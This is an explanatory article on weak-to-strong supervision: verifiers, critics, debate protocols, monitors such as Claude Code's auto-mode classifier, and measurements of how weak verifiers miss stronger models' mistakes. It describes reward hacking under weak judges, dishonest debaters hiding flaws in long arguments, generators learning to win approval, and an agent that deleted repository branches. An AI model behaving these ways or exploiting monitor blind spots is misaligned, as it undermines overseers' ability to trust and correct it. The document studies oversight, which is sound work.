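# Using Less Capable AI Models to Supervise and Verify More Capable Ones

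## What are the roles in a pipeline of several AI models?

Many AI systems split a task among several language models. One model produces an answer, another checks it, and others may look for faults or watch for dangerous actions. The checking model is sometimes less capable than the model it checks, either because a small model is cheaper to run or because researchers want to simulate a problem they expect in the future, when people have to supervise AI systems that outperform them.

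*The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026) describes one such pipeline at OpenHands, a company that builds coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands to complete programming tasks on their own. A large model writes the code. While it works, a small model reads the log of its actions and scores how likely the run is to succeed. A low score can stop the run or send the large model back to try again. Once the large model submits its changes, a review agent checks them for bugs, security holes and missing tests. Another agent installs the program, opens it in a browser or at the command line, and tries the changed features as a user would to see what breaks.

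The small model has about four billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it on code written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two much more capable models from Anthropic.

### Who reads what, and who decides

Papers use different names for the same role. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses "solver" for what *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls a "generator". Wang and colleagues call their small scoring model a "critic", although it does a verifier's job. The table sorts the roles by what each one reads and by its authority, which here means the power to accept, reject or stop an output, not the ability to produce one.

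| Role | What it reads | What it may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | The task | The content of its own answer, code or action |
| Verifier (a model or a program) | The task and the generator's output | Whether to accept or reject the output |
| Reviewer | The task and the generator's full answer | The final answer, which it writes itself, keeping or changing the generator's |
| Critic | The task and the generator's output | Nothing: it argues for or against the output, or gives advice |
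| Judge | The task, the output and any critique | The verdict that settles the matter or sets the reward |
| Monitor | An agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both | Whether to flag misconduct and, in some systems, whether to block the action |

The difference between a verifier and a reviewer matters a lot when the generator is right. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, Zhang and Shrestha (2026) gave reviewers the question and the generator's full response, told them the response might be right or wrong, and took the reviewer's solution as the final answer. A reviewer can therefore supply a correct answer the generator never reached, or replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A verifier can do neither, and its worst mistakes are rejecting a correct answer and accepting a wrong one.

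A critic tries to persuade the judge but has no vote. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and, as critic, to argue that the solutions were wrong. A smaller model, the judge, read the problem, the solution and the critique, but not the solver's or critic's private reasoning, and voted eight times. If six of the eight votes backed the solution, the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so the critic could gain only by persuading the judge.

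Some critics advise instead of attacking. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained critics of four and eight billion parameters to read a larger coding agent's work every five or ten steps and point out its main errors, such as repeating a command that keeps failing. The critics give general direction but no commands to run. Their advice goes into the text the agent works from, and the agent still chooses every action.

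Monitors read a run in progress, and designers have to choose what to show them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 allows or blocks risky actions before they happen. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's prose or the output of its tools. If the classifier saw the prose, the agent could talk it into a bad decision. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and asks a person. Auto mode is now the default for individual and team subscribers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

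OpenAI's Codex has a similar arrangement, in which a separate agent decides whether to allow any action that would leave the sandbox, the restricted space where the coding agent normally works. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain that they keep the two roles separate because developers optimise the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle.

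A single component can hold several roles at once. The review agent at OpenHands comments on particular lines, as a critic does, but it also issues a verdict and a risk rating, and a high rating sends the change to a human instead of letting it merge automatically. OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "monitor" broadly enough to include automated code review, which it classes as an output monitor, to run alongside monitors of an agent's reasoning, its actions and the activity inside its network.

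### What "weaker" means

One model is weaker than another only at a particular task. Researchers usually measure the difference, called the capability gap, by having each model do the task alone and comparing their accuracy. Zhang and Shrestha ranked twelve models separately in mathematics, knowledge, code and reasoning, so a model could be the stronger partner in one subject and the weaker in another. The gaps in their 48 pairs ranged from 0.5 to 39.6 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues drew 64 answers to each problem from every model and used the share that were correct, so one lucky guess has little effect.

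Where nobody has run such a test, a model's size is a rough guide to its ability. Qwen3-32B comes from the same family as OpenHands' small scoring model and is eight times as large. When Gandhi and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B without a critic, it resolved only 8.8% of the 500 real programming issues in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, so the small model could presumably do very little of the work it grades.

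Which of two models is more capable can also change during an experiment. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' study solved 66.7% of the validation problems when it worked alone. The model under training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so the "weak" judge was better at mathematics for the first few steps. None of these figures measures how well a model checks answers. Researchers have to measure that separately, because a model that cannot solve a problem may still recognise a bad answer to it.

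### When supervision acts

Supervision can act on a model in training, on answers it has finished, or on an agent in the middle of a run.

In training, the supervisor supplies labels or rewards. With labels, the weaker model gives the answers it thinks are right, and the stronger model learns from them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used this set-up at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. With rewards, the stronger model produces its own answers, and people, another model or a program score them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

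In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate reward model on those comparisons. Developers then train the language model, which has already learned from human demonstrations, to produce answers that the reward model scores higher, as *RLNVR* (2025) describes.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human raters with a language model. This costs much less, but the outcome depends on how well the AI rater matches human judgment. The statistical overview *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats this question as central.

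Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name, replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for instance by comparing it with a known solution. The model receives a fixed reward if its answer passes the check and nothing if it fails.

A weaker model can act as the supervisor in RLAIF. RLVR needs no such supervisor, but it works only for tasks where someone can write a test for correct answers.

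A supervisor can accept, reject or rewrite a finished answer, or choose one of several. Wang and colleagues used their small model to choose among eight attempts at each of 148 programming problems, all of which had both successful and failed attempts. Choosing the attempt with the highest score solved 73.8% of the problems, compared with 57.9% for choosing at random. Accepting the first attempt that scored above 0.5 did about as well and needed an average of 1.35 attempts instead of eight. They also used the scores to choose training examples for a 30-billion-parameter coding model, whose success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 46.6% to 47.8%. That is six more problems out of 500 and could easily be chance.

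A supervisor of a running agent has to judge unfinished work. It can flag a problem, stop the agent or, in milder cases, prompt a correction. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) lists continuing, stopping and refining as the choices that a score can guide. Timing matters more here than for finished answers. Anthropic's log of past incidents includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. Checking only the finished work would have been too late to prevent the deletion.

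### Counting a verifier's mistakes

A verifier can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one, so describing its errors takes two numbers. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of wrong answers it rejects.

Suppose a generator writes 100 answers, 80 of them correct, and the verifier accepts 95% of the correct ones, or 76. If the verifier rejects only 20% of the wrong answers, it also accepts 16 wrong ones, so 82.6% of the accepted answers (76 of 92) are correct. If it rejects 70% of the wrong answers, it accepts only 6 wrong ones, and 92.7% of the accepted answers (76 of 82) are correct.

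Lu and colleagues call the improvement verifier gain: accuracy among accepted answers minus the generator's own accuracy. In the example the gain is 2.6 points for the first verifier and 12.7 for the second, although both treat correct answers identically. In general, if the generator's accuracy is *a*, the gain is

*a* × TPR / (*a* × TPR + (1 − *a*) × (1 − TNR)) − *a*

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. The gain is above zero only if the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. A verifier that accepts everything has a gain of exactly zero, yet its verdict is right on 80 of the 100 answers. The first verifier in the example is also right on 80 (76 correct answers accepted, 4 wrong ones rejected), so plain verifier accuracy cannot tell it apart from a rubber stamp.

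*SWE-Critix* (2026), a project to train verifiers for coding agents' work, started from a model that accepted nearly all incorrect work (a true negative rate near zero). Training raised that rate to 64%, with a true positive rate of 85%. A verifier with those rates would reject 12 of the correct answers among the 100 above, but 90.4% of the answers it accepted would be correct, a gain of 10.4 points.

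Verifier gain doesn't account for the correct answers that a verifier rejects. It assumes that the generator keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer, and each further try costs money. Lu and colleagues tested the measure on 144 pairs of models with up to ten attempts per problem, and its predictions matched the actual improvements more closely as the number of attempts grew. If the pipeline allows only one try, the verifiers in the worked example would deliver 76 correct answers, compared with 80 from the generator alone.

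Reports on monitors often reverse the terms and count misconduct as the "positive" case. Anthropic reports that auto mode's classifier has a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary actions and a false negative rate of 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. In a verifier's terms, the classifier accepts 99.6% of acceptable actions and rejects 83% of bad ones, though the second figure is based on about nine misses.

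Training experiments need a different measure, because there the supervisor changes the model instead of filtering its answers. Burns and colleagues introduced performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (result − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on true answers. If the baseline is 60%, the ceiling 80% and the result 75%, the method has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points between baseline and ceiling, or 0.75. A value of 0 means no improvement on the baseline, and 1 means the weak supervision worked as well as true answers.

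The meaning of the percentage of the gap recovered depends on the baseline. Burns and colleagues use the weak supervisor's own accuracy. Kenton and colleagues use the accuracy of the same strong model after ordinary RLAIF, 72.6%, and their ceiling is its accuracy after RLVR, 77.3%. They report that debate reached 74.7%, which recovered 45% of that gap, or about two percentage points. Because the baselines differ, this 45% is not comparable with figures from Burns and colleagues.

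### Sandwiching

Measures like these need somebody who has the right answers but stays out of the supervision. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed an experiment of this shape in 2021 under the name "sandwiching". Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, worked it out in detail and ran a first version at Anthropic. (Scalable oversight means supervision that keeps working when the system outperforms its supervisors.)

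The design uses a model that is better at a task than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts or from anything experts have written. The experts take part only at the end, when they check how well the non-experts did. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical text.

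The first trial was simpler. Answer keys to two multiple-choice tests replaced the experts, and the participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. People who worked with the unreliable assistant beat the model alone by about 10 points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The results come from only four people per test. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group who had outscored the model without help and so could not represent a weak supervisor.

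Burns and colleagues used much the same setup, but without people. A small model replaces the non-expert, a large model is the system under supervision, and the true labels replace the experts. Researchers can therefore repeat the experiment with any pair of models without recruiting anyone.

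## Why give the deciding role to a weaker model?

Burns and colleagues had a small model supervise a more capable one to study a problem people may face with future models. RLHF works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. If a future model writes a million lines of complicated code, people may be unable to tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. Researchers cannot experiment on that model yet, but they can reproduce the gap in ability between supervisor and model on a smaller scale.

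The rehearsal is informative only if small models make the kinds of mistakes people would make, and they may not. A small model might label examples almost at random when the task is too hard for it, while people tend to share mistakes, such as favouring answers that flatter them. A strong model can average out random errors in its training data, but it will learn consistent ones. Burns and colleagues also assume that the strong model already knows the task from its earlier training, so the supervisor only has to bring out that ability, not teach it.

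Sometimes a developer has no better judge. When a company trains a model more capable than any it has built before, the best judge available is the previous generation, and Kenton and colleagues call this a natural way for AI development to proceed. An older idea, bootstrapping, extends this into a chain in which people align a model slightly more capable than themselves, that model helps to align a slightly more capable one, and so on. This works only if each new model learns the task rather than the judge's blind spots. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and this happened sooner with a weaker judge. Small losses could also add up. If each generation kept 95% of what its supervisor got right and added nothing of its own, about 60% would be left after ten generations.

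Trust is another reason. Developers have had longer to test an older model, and a small model is presumably less able to plan a deception and carry it out unnoticed. Some safety researchers therefore use trusted weaker models to guard against deliberate misconduct by stronger ones. But an honest model will still approve flawed work if it misses a hidden flaw. Past tests are also weak evidence of how a model will behave in a new job, especially if it must read text written by a more capable model.

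Accountants and security engineers have a rule that nobody approves their own work. The employee who enters an invoice may not release the payment, so fraud takes two people. OpenAI gave a similar reason for separating Codex's reviewer from its main agent. The approver has to be independent but doesn't have to be more skilled. A clerk can compare the invoice with a purchase order and a delivery note, neither of which came from the person asking for the money. A weak model that reads only the generator's answer has no such independent evidence. If both models learned from much the same text, they may also share misconceptions.

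Another reason is cost, since human time is too expensive for people to judge every answer. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) therefore proposed training a model to predict the human verdict. They argued that this model could be less capable than the ones it judges, and learn from less data, because judging is easier than arguing.

A verifier that is cheap to run can still be poor value. The verifier in the earlier example accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects only 20% of wrong ones. If the generator is right 80% of the time, it has to write about 109 answers for 100 to be accepted, and about 17 of those 100 will be wrong, compared with 20 without the verifier. Avoiding each mistake therefore takes more than three extra answers from the expensive model, in addition to the cost of checking.

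The rehearsal is useful even if it fails, but the other arrangements make sense only if a model can judge work it could not have produced.

### Is checking easier than producing?

For some problems, checking an answer is clearly easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check them with one multiplication. The difference grows with the size of the number. Nobody has found a fast way for ordinary computers to factor numbers with many hundreds of digits, but multiplying the factors takes a fraction of a second. The factors are a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a weak checker can verify without trusting whoever found it.

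*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) gives another example. To prove that a network has a Hamiltonian tour, a round trip that visits every point exactly once, it is enough to show the tour. A tour is easy to check, even in a large network where finding one is very hard.

Computer scientists call a method efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length ("polynomial time"). The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that such a method can solve. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a certificate, or proof, that such a method can check. Computer scientists have long believed that NP is larger than P. If they are right, checking an answer is easier than finding one for some problems.

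This doesn't mean that checking is always easy. Showing someone a tour of a network proves that one exists, but nobody knows how to give a short proof for every network that has no tour. Similarly, an input that crashes a program proves that the program has a bug, and a weak model can confirm this by running the program on that input. But to accept a program, a verifier has to conclude that no such input exists, and there may be no short proof of that for it to check.

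Irving and colleagues describe a case where checking an answer is about as hard as producing it. When AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, proposes a move in Go, only a player about as strong as AlphaZero can judge it. But a second copy of AlphaZero can play against the first until the game ends, and then a novice can count the score. Much of the theory tries to do the same for other questions by having capable parties do the hard work so that the judge only has to check the last step.

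### Proof by questioning

In a 1985 conference paper, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced proofs in which the recipient, called the verifier, does more than read. It asks questions, some of them chosen at random, of the party giving the proof, called the prover. The prover may be powerful, but nobody has to trust it. The verifier has only a tiny probability of accepting a false claim.

Suppose a prover claims that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. The verifier cannot work out whether this is true, but it can test the prover. It secretly picks one of the two networks at random, shuffles the labels and asks the prover which network it started from. If the networks differ, a capable prover gets this right every time. If they are the same network under different labels, the shuffled copy could have come from either, so the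 prover can only guess. A lying prover has about a one in a million chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row, so after 20 correct answers the verifier can be nearly certain that the networks differ.

*Lecture Notes 22*, from a university course on complexity theory, traces how, in a few weeks at the end of 1989, researchers worked out how much a limited verifier can check. On 26 December Adi Shamir showed that a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE, and to no problem outside it. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. The result is called IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proofs. Barrington and Maciel (2000) compare this to games in *Lecture 14*, noting that the ability to ask random questions gives a limited verifier as much power as a clever opponent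 would.

The proof turns a logical formula into a polynomial. The prover makes claims about the polynomial, and the verifier tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a false claim almost always fails.

This works only for tasks with a precise mathematical definition. A judge can ask a person whether a clause in a contract is fair, but nobody can express that person's judgement as a polynomial. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that consult a black box, a source such as human judgement that answers questions without revealing how it reaches the answers.

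### Two provers instead of one

Irving and colleagues get around this by adding a second prover that argues against the first. The two take turns making statements in a zero-sum game, and a judge decides which one won.

Write *H* for the judge, a polynomial-time procedure that answers yes or no, and *q* for the question. A judge working alone computes *H*(*q*) and can settle only problems in P. If Alice may submit evidence *x*, the answer is yes when

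∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*),

meaning that some *x* convinces the judge. That covers NP. If Bob may reply with *y*, Alice wins when

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*),

meaning that she has a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". Irving and colleagues' theorem is that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge under whom optimal play gives the right answer. The proof is very short, because every problem in PSPACE has a formula of this alternating shape. It also still works when the judge consults a black box.

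Counting primes illustrates how a weaker judge can settle a debate between stronger models. There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose Alice claims there are 173. She also has to state how many lie below 512, which fixes how many lie above. The true counts are 97 and 75, so if her total is wrong, at least one of her two counts is wrong too. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half again. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. For numbers of up to 100 bits, the debate takes about 100 rounds, even though the range contains 2¹⁰⁰ numbers. The judge only has to do some addition and one primality test.

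A judge can decide a debate after reading very little of it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits the judge must inspect. If a circuit of *s* logic gates can compute the answer, log₂(*s*) + 3 bits are enough. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate. The other, Bob, names one gate where she went wrong, and the judge looks up that gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit with about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 to learn which gate Bob means and three to check it.

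These results depend on strong assumptions. The debaters in both papers have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, so if a refutation exists, the honest side finds it. The judge has to get the final step right, but people might not, since they tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, a concern that Irving and colleagues raise. Training also has to bring real models close to optimal play. Irving and colleagues' argument depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can show where it holds. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate requires two equally able and properly motivated models, one of which must be telling the truth, and this may not be realistic.

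### Long arguments with a hidden flaw

Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* (2020) that the assumption of unlimited computing power matters a great deal. They had people debate physics questions in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters learned to build long arguments that contained a fatal error, without knowing where the error was. The honest debater could be sure that the conclusion was false and still be unable to say which step was wrong.

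Barnes and Christiano give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number. A fast test shows that it is a product of smaller primes but doesn't find them, and nobody has published them. A dishonest debater who denies that these factors exist can pick some number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one could also factor the number. The honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof.

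They doubt that this example would fool anyone in practice, because a judge can see that factoring is much harder than following the honest proof. The arguments about physics were harder to tell apart. To build a misleading argument, the dishonest debater picks a plausible subclaim that would help the case and has about an even chance of being true if the main answer is false. The debater then defends the subclaim in the same way, and repeats this many times. The result is a large tree of reasonable-looking claims, some false, that together support the wrong answer.

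Spot checks don't help the judge much. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, checking ten at random finds it 1% of the time. The judge usually can't tell the flawed argument from an honest one, because every step it inspects looks fine in both. In one honest argument that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, less than half of the argument tree contained around 30 claims, and the judge often needed at least 99% confidence in a single claim to favour the honest side.

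They conclude that debaters with limited computing power can establish little more than what somebody could write out and check in full. In complexity theory terms, the problems debate can settle shrink from PSPACE to MA, which is NP with a checker that may use randomness. This is a serious loss, because experts are often right about things they cannot prove to a layperson step by step. A doctor may recognise a disease from having seen hundreds of cases, and a strong model may reach correct answers similarly.

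### Attempts to repair debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 answer is doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice writes out her complete reasoning, Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and human raters check only that step. Since Bob can go through the record himself, an honest Bob needs only polynomial time to find an error, even if a dishonest Alice has unlimited computing power. If the raters' answers are consistent, the number of questions they must answer doesn't grow with the length of the record. For a long legal contract, raters would read a few sentences instead of the whole document for every training example.

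Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover questions that people don't always answer the same way. Suppose one model, Alice, is reviewing studies on caffeine and learning, and leaves one out as badly designed. She must also predict what share of raters would agree, say three quarters. If the opposing model, Bob, objects, raters vote on that one study, and Alice wins if her prediction was close enough. The number of votes needed doesn't grow with the length of the task, but it does grow with the square of a quantity *K*, which measures how much a small shift in the raters' answers can change the final result. Even with *K* = 1, the protocol as written calls for millions of votes on the disputed step, though a tighter analysis could presumably reduce that.

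The bigger drawback is that Alice must be able to produce an argument that people could check in full if they had the time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that she may not be able to, because a computation that is short in the form a model uses can be impossibly long in a form that people can judge. Designers then want debates that break the long form into pieces and explore only a few of them, but these debates are vulnerable to obfuscated arguments.

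Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep the shortcut by changing Bob's job. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks his estimate is wrong and states whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question a person can answer. Alice's reward is larger the further off Bob's estimate was, provided she got the direction right.

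Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither Alice nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. The one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points and she gains little. If she repeats this with that subclaim's own subclaims, his error shrinks to about one point. Hiding the flaw from Bob doesn't help her if she can't find it either. In code review, Bob could say that part of the program looks risky and ask for tests without having to find the bug.

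The drawback is that Bob can also defeat a true argument by doubting many of its parts a little. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of flipping, for some modest number *ρ*. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so *ρ* is 4. In a proof of 100 steps that all have to hold, *ρ* is 100, because a single error in a random place ruins the conclusion even though each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong.

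If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the claim even when it is true. That may be the safer error, but it excludes many true claims. "This program has no security holes" is naturally an unstable claim, since one hole anywhere makes it false.

Even a stable argument guarantees only a weak training signal. With *ρ* = 4 and five levels of subclaims, Alice's guaranteed average reward for honesty is only 1/4,096, on a scale from −1 to 1. The bound on Bob's computation grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim per level, so Alice can use only a few per level. A July 2026 revision also corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

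UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists further open problems. Prover-estimator debate drops counterarguments, which were the point of the original proposal, and it is unclear how to restore them without bringing back obfuscation. An honest Alice also has to estimate probabilities well enough to know which of Bob's estimates to challenge.

Chen and colleagues drop the second debater. Their verifier questions a single prover about a computation that relies on many human judgements, and checks a sample of those judgements directly. This works if changing a small share of the judgements would not change the final answer. If errors in 1% of them would leave the answer unchanged, one version of the protocol needs on the order of 100 checks, however many judgements the computation uses. Other researchers had already proved that no such method works for every computation,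 because if the result depends on every judgement, the verifier has to check them all. The protocol therefore has trouble with much the same kind of argument as prover-estimator debate, though its design is very different.

### Proof checkers

When checking a step takes little computation, an alternative is to check every step. Barnes and Christiano note that with enough computing power, both debaters could write out their entire proofs and a checker could go through them line by line. Mathematicians already have such checkers. Lean, for example, is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, and its kernel, a comparatively small program, tests whether each step follows from the rules.

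The kernel is a very weak judge. It has no mathematical intuition and could not find an interesting proof. Yet it can certify a proof by a model that is far better at mathematics than any person, even if the proof is thousands of pages long and depends on every line. Unless the kernel itself has a bug, it will reject any proof with an invalid step, however persuasive the proof is and however capable the model that wrote it.

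But Lean can only certify the theorem as somebody typed it in. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. If the person who writes it in Lean leaves out "positive", the statement is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A model could then disprove it in one line, and Lean would correctly accept the disproof. Somebody who understands the mathematics still has to read the statement and every definition it uses. That is usually far less work than reading the proof, but no program can do it by applying the rules of logic.

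Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran into a mild form of this in 2023, when they used Lean to verify their theorem about debates with varying human judgements. The Lean version uses an outside source of random numbers, while in the paper the debaters generate them together. Some of the constants also differ, and they tell readers who are unsure to trust the ones in Lean. Neither version of the theorem can establish that real human raters behave like the ones in the model.

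Most work that people want from AI has no formal statement. Nobody can write in Lean that a contract is fair or that a summary leaves out nothing important. A model has to judge such work by reading it, so the gap in ability between the weaker and stronger models matters again.

### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole studied the same problem in companies. They distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over decisions. A manager may have to sign off on every project, but if only the engineer knows which projects are good, the manager will mostly approve what the engineer proposes.

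In their model, the manager learns what the available projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does with probability *e*. An informed manager picks the best project. An uninformed one approves whatever an informed subordinate recommends, because choosing blindly could be disastrous. The subordinate's favourite also suits the manager with probability *α*. If a good project is worth *B*, the manager can expect

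*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B*,

minus the cost of gathering information.

Suppose a weak judge is the manager and a strong generator is the subordinate. The judge can work out for itself whether an answer is good in 20% of cases, and the generator knows in 90%. The judge then makes the real decision in 20% of cases, while in another 72% the generator decides and the judge approves its choice. If the generator's preferences match the judge's in 95% of cases, the judge gets 88% of the possible benefit. If they match in only half, it gets 56%. Almost all of this difference comes from the generator, since the judge has the same formal power in both cases.

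The main objection to putting a weaker model in charge is that, as the capability gap widens, the judge's approvals will depend less on whether the work is right and more on what the generator submits. If the judge approves nearly everything, as SWE-Critix's verifier did before training, the outcome depends on whether the generator has the right goals, which the supervision was supposed to ensure. Training could make this worse. If the generator is rewarded for the judge's approval, it learns to aim for approval, and *α* can fall while the judge's verdicts look better and better.

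The comparison with companies is imperfect. In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates put less effort into finding good projects when managers overrule them often, so a manager can gain by knowing less. A language model doesn't get discouraged, although a judge that keeps rejecting good but unfamiliar solutions could train it to stop offering them. Formal authority is also useful without information, because a judge that cannot tell good work from bad can still stop everything. This helps when a mistake would be catastrophic and delay does little harm.

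Certificates, interactive proofs and proof checkers inform a judge without making it more capable. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they raise *E*, the probability that the judge is informed, and for the validity of a Lean proof they raise it almost to 1. A critic can also raise *E* if the judge checks the critic's claims. If the judge accepts those claims without checking them, real authority passes to the critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports signs of this in two of its five model pairs, where the judge did far less checking of its own after receiving a critique.

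## How well do weaker models catch the mistakes of stronger ones?

Most answers come without a certificate that a weak checker could test, so a verifier has to read the answer and judge whether it is correct. Zhou and colleagues measured how well models do this on 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning. They used 14 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each model wrote answers and checked answers from all 15 models, including its own. To check an answer, a model read it alongside the problem, without the official solution, then wrote out its reasoning and finished with "correct" or "incorrect".

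Verifiers caught a smaller share of the mistakes made by stronger generators. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every generator had made at least one mistake, so the drop doesn't simply reflect strong models failing on harder problems. Verifiers accepted most correct answers from every generator, and nearly all of those from the strongest ones.

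A drop like that removes most of the benefit of checking. If the generator is right 80% of the time, as in the earlier example, and the verifier accepts 95% of the correct answers, the gain from checking would fall from about 12 points to about 2.

### Mistakes without surface signs

Weak models often make mistakes that a reader can spot without knowing the correct answer. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B had to find the probability that the sum is even when two people each pick one of the first six primes at random. It correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted those cases as even and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the answer, which it could have done just by noticing the contradiction.

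A strong model is more likely to miss a case at the start and then reason correctly from there. The resulting answer doesn't contradict itself, so the verifier has to notice that a case is missing. To test this explanation on a larger scale, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic mathematical errors and missing final answers. Wrong answers from stronger generators had any of these faults less often.

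### Verifiers that solve the problem themselves

Verifiers were more likely to accept a correct answer on easy problems than on hard ones, but their ability to catch mistakes showed no clear trend with difficulty.

Verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so a mistake in their own solution can lead them to reject a correct answer. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball into hers. The bags end up with the same contents if Bob picks either of the two matching balls among his six, so the probability is 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the smallest models in the study, got this right, but GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections contained a mistake in its own solution.

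A verifier that judges answers by comparing them with its own can do worse than a coin toss. On a question with three options, a verifier that always picks a wrong one rejects every correct answer. It rejects a wrong answer only if the generator chose the other wrong option, which happens about half the time. Its true positive rate of 0% and true negative rate of about 50% average about 25%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Some verifiers did score below 50% on the hardest reasoning problems.

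A verifier that works this way gets little of the advantage that checking is supposed to have over producing an answer. It can also underrate stronger models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for marking other models. This judge underrated models more accurate than itself because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong. It overrated less accurate models because it marked any mistake they shared with it as correct.

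Zhou and colleagues' verifiers read the whole solution, which seems to help. They accepted nearly all correct answers from the strongest generators, presumably including some they could not have found themselves. But the clear reasoning that helps a weak verifier recognise a correct answer may also lead it to accept a wrong one.

### When a better verifier helps

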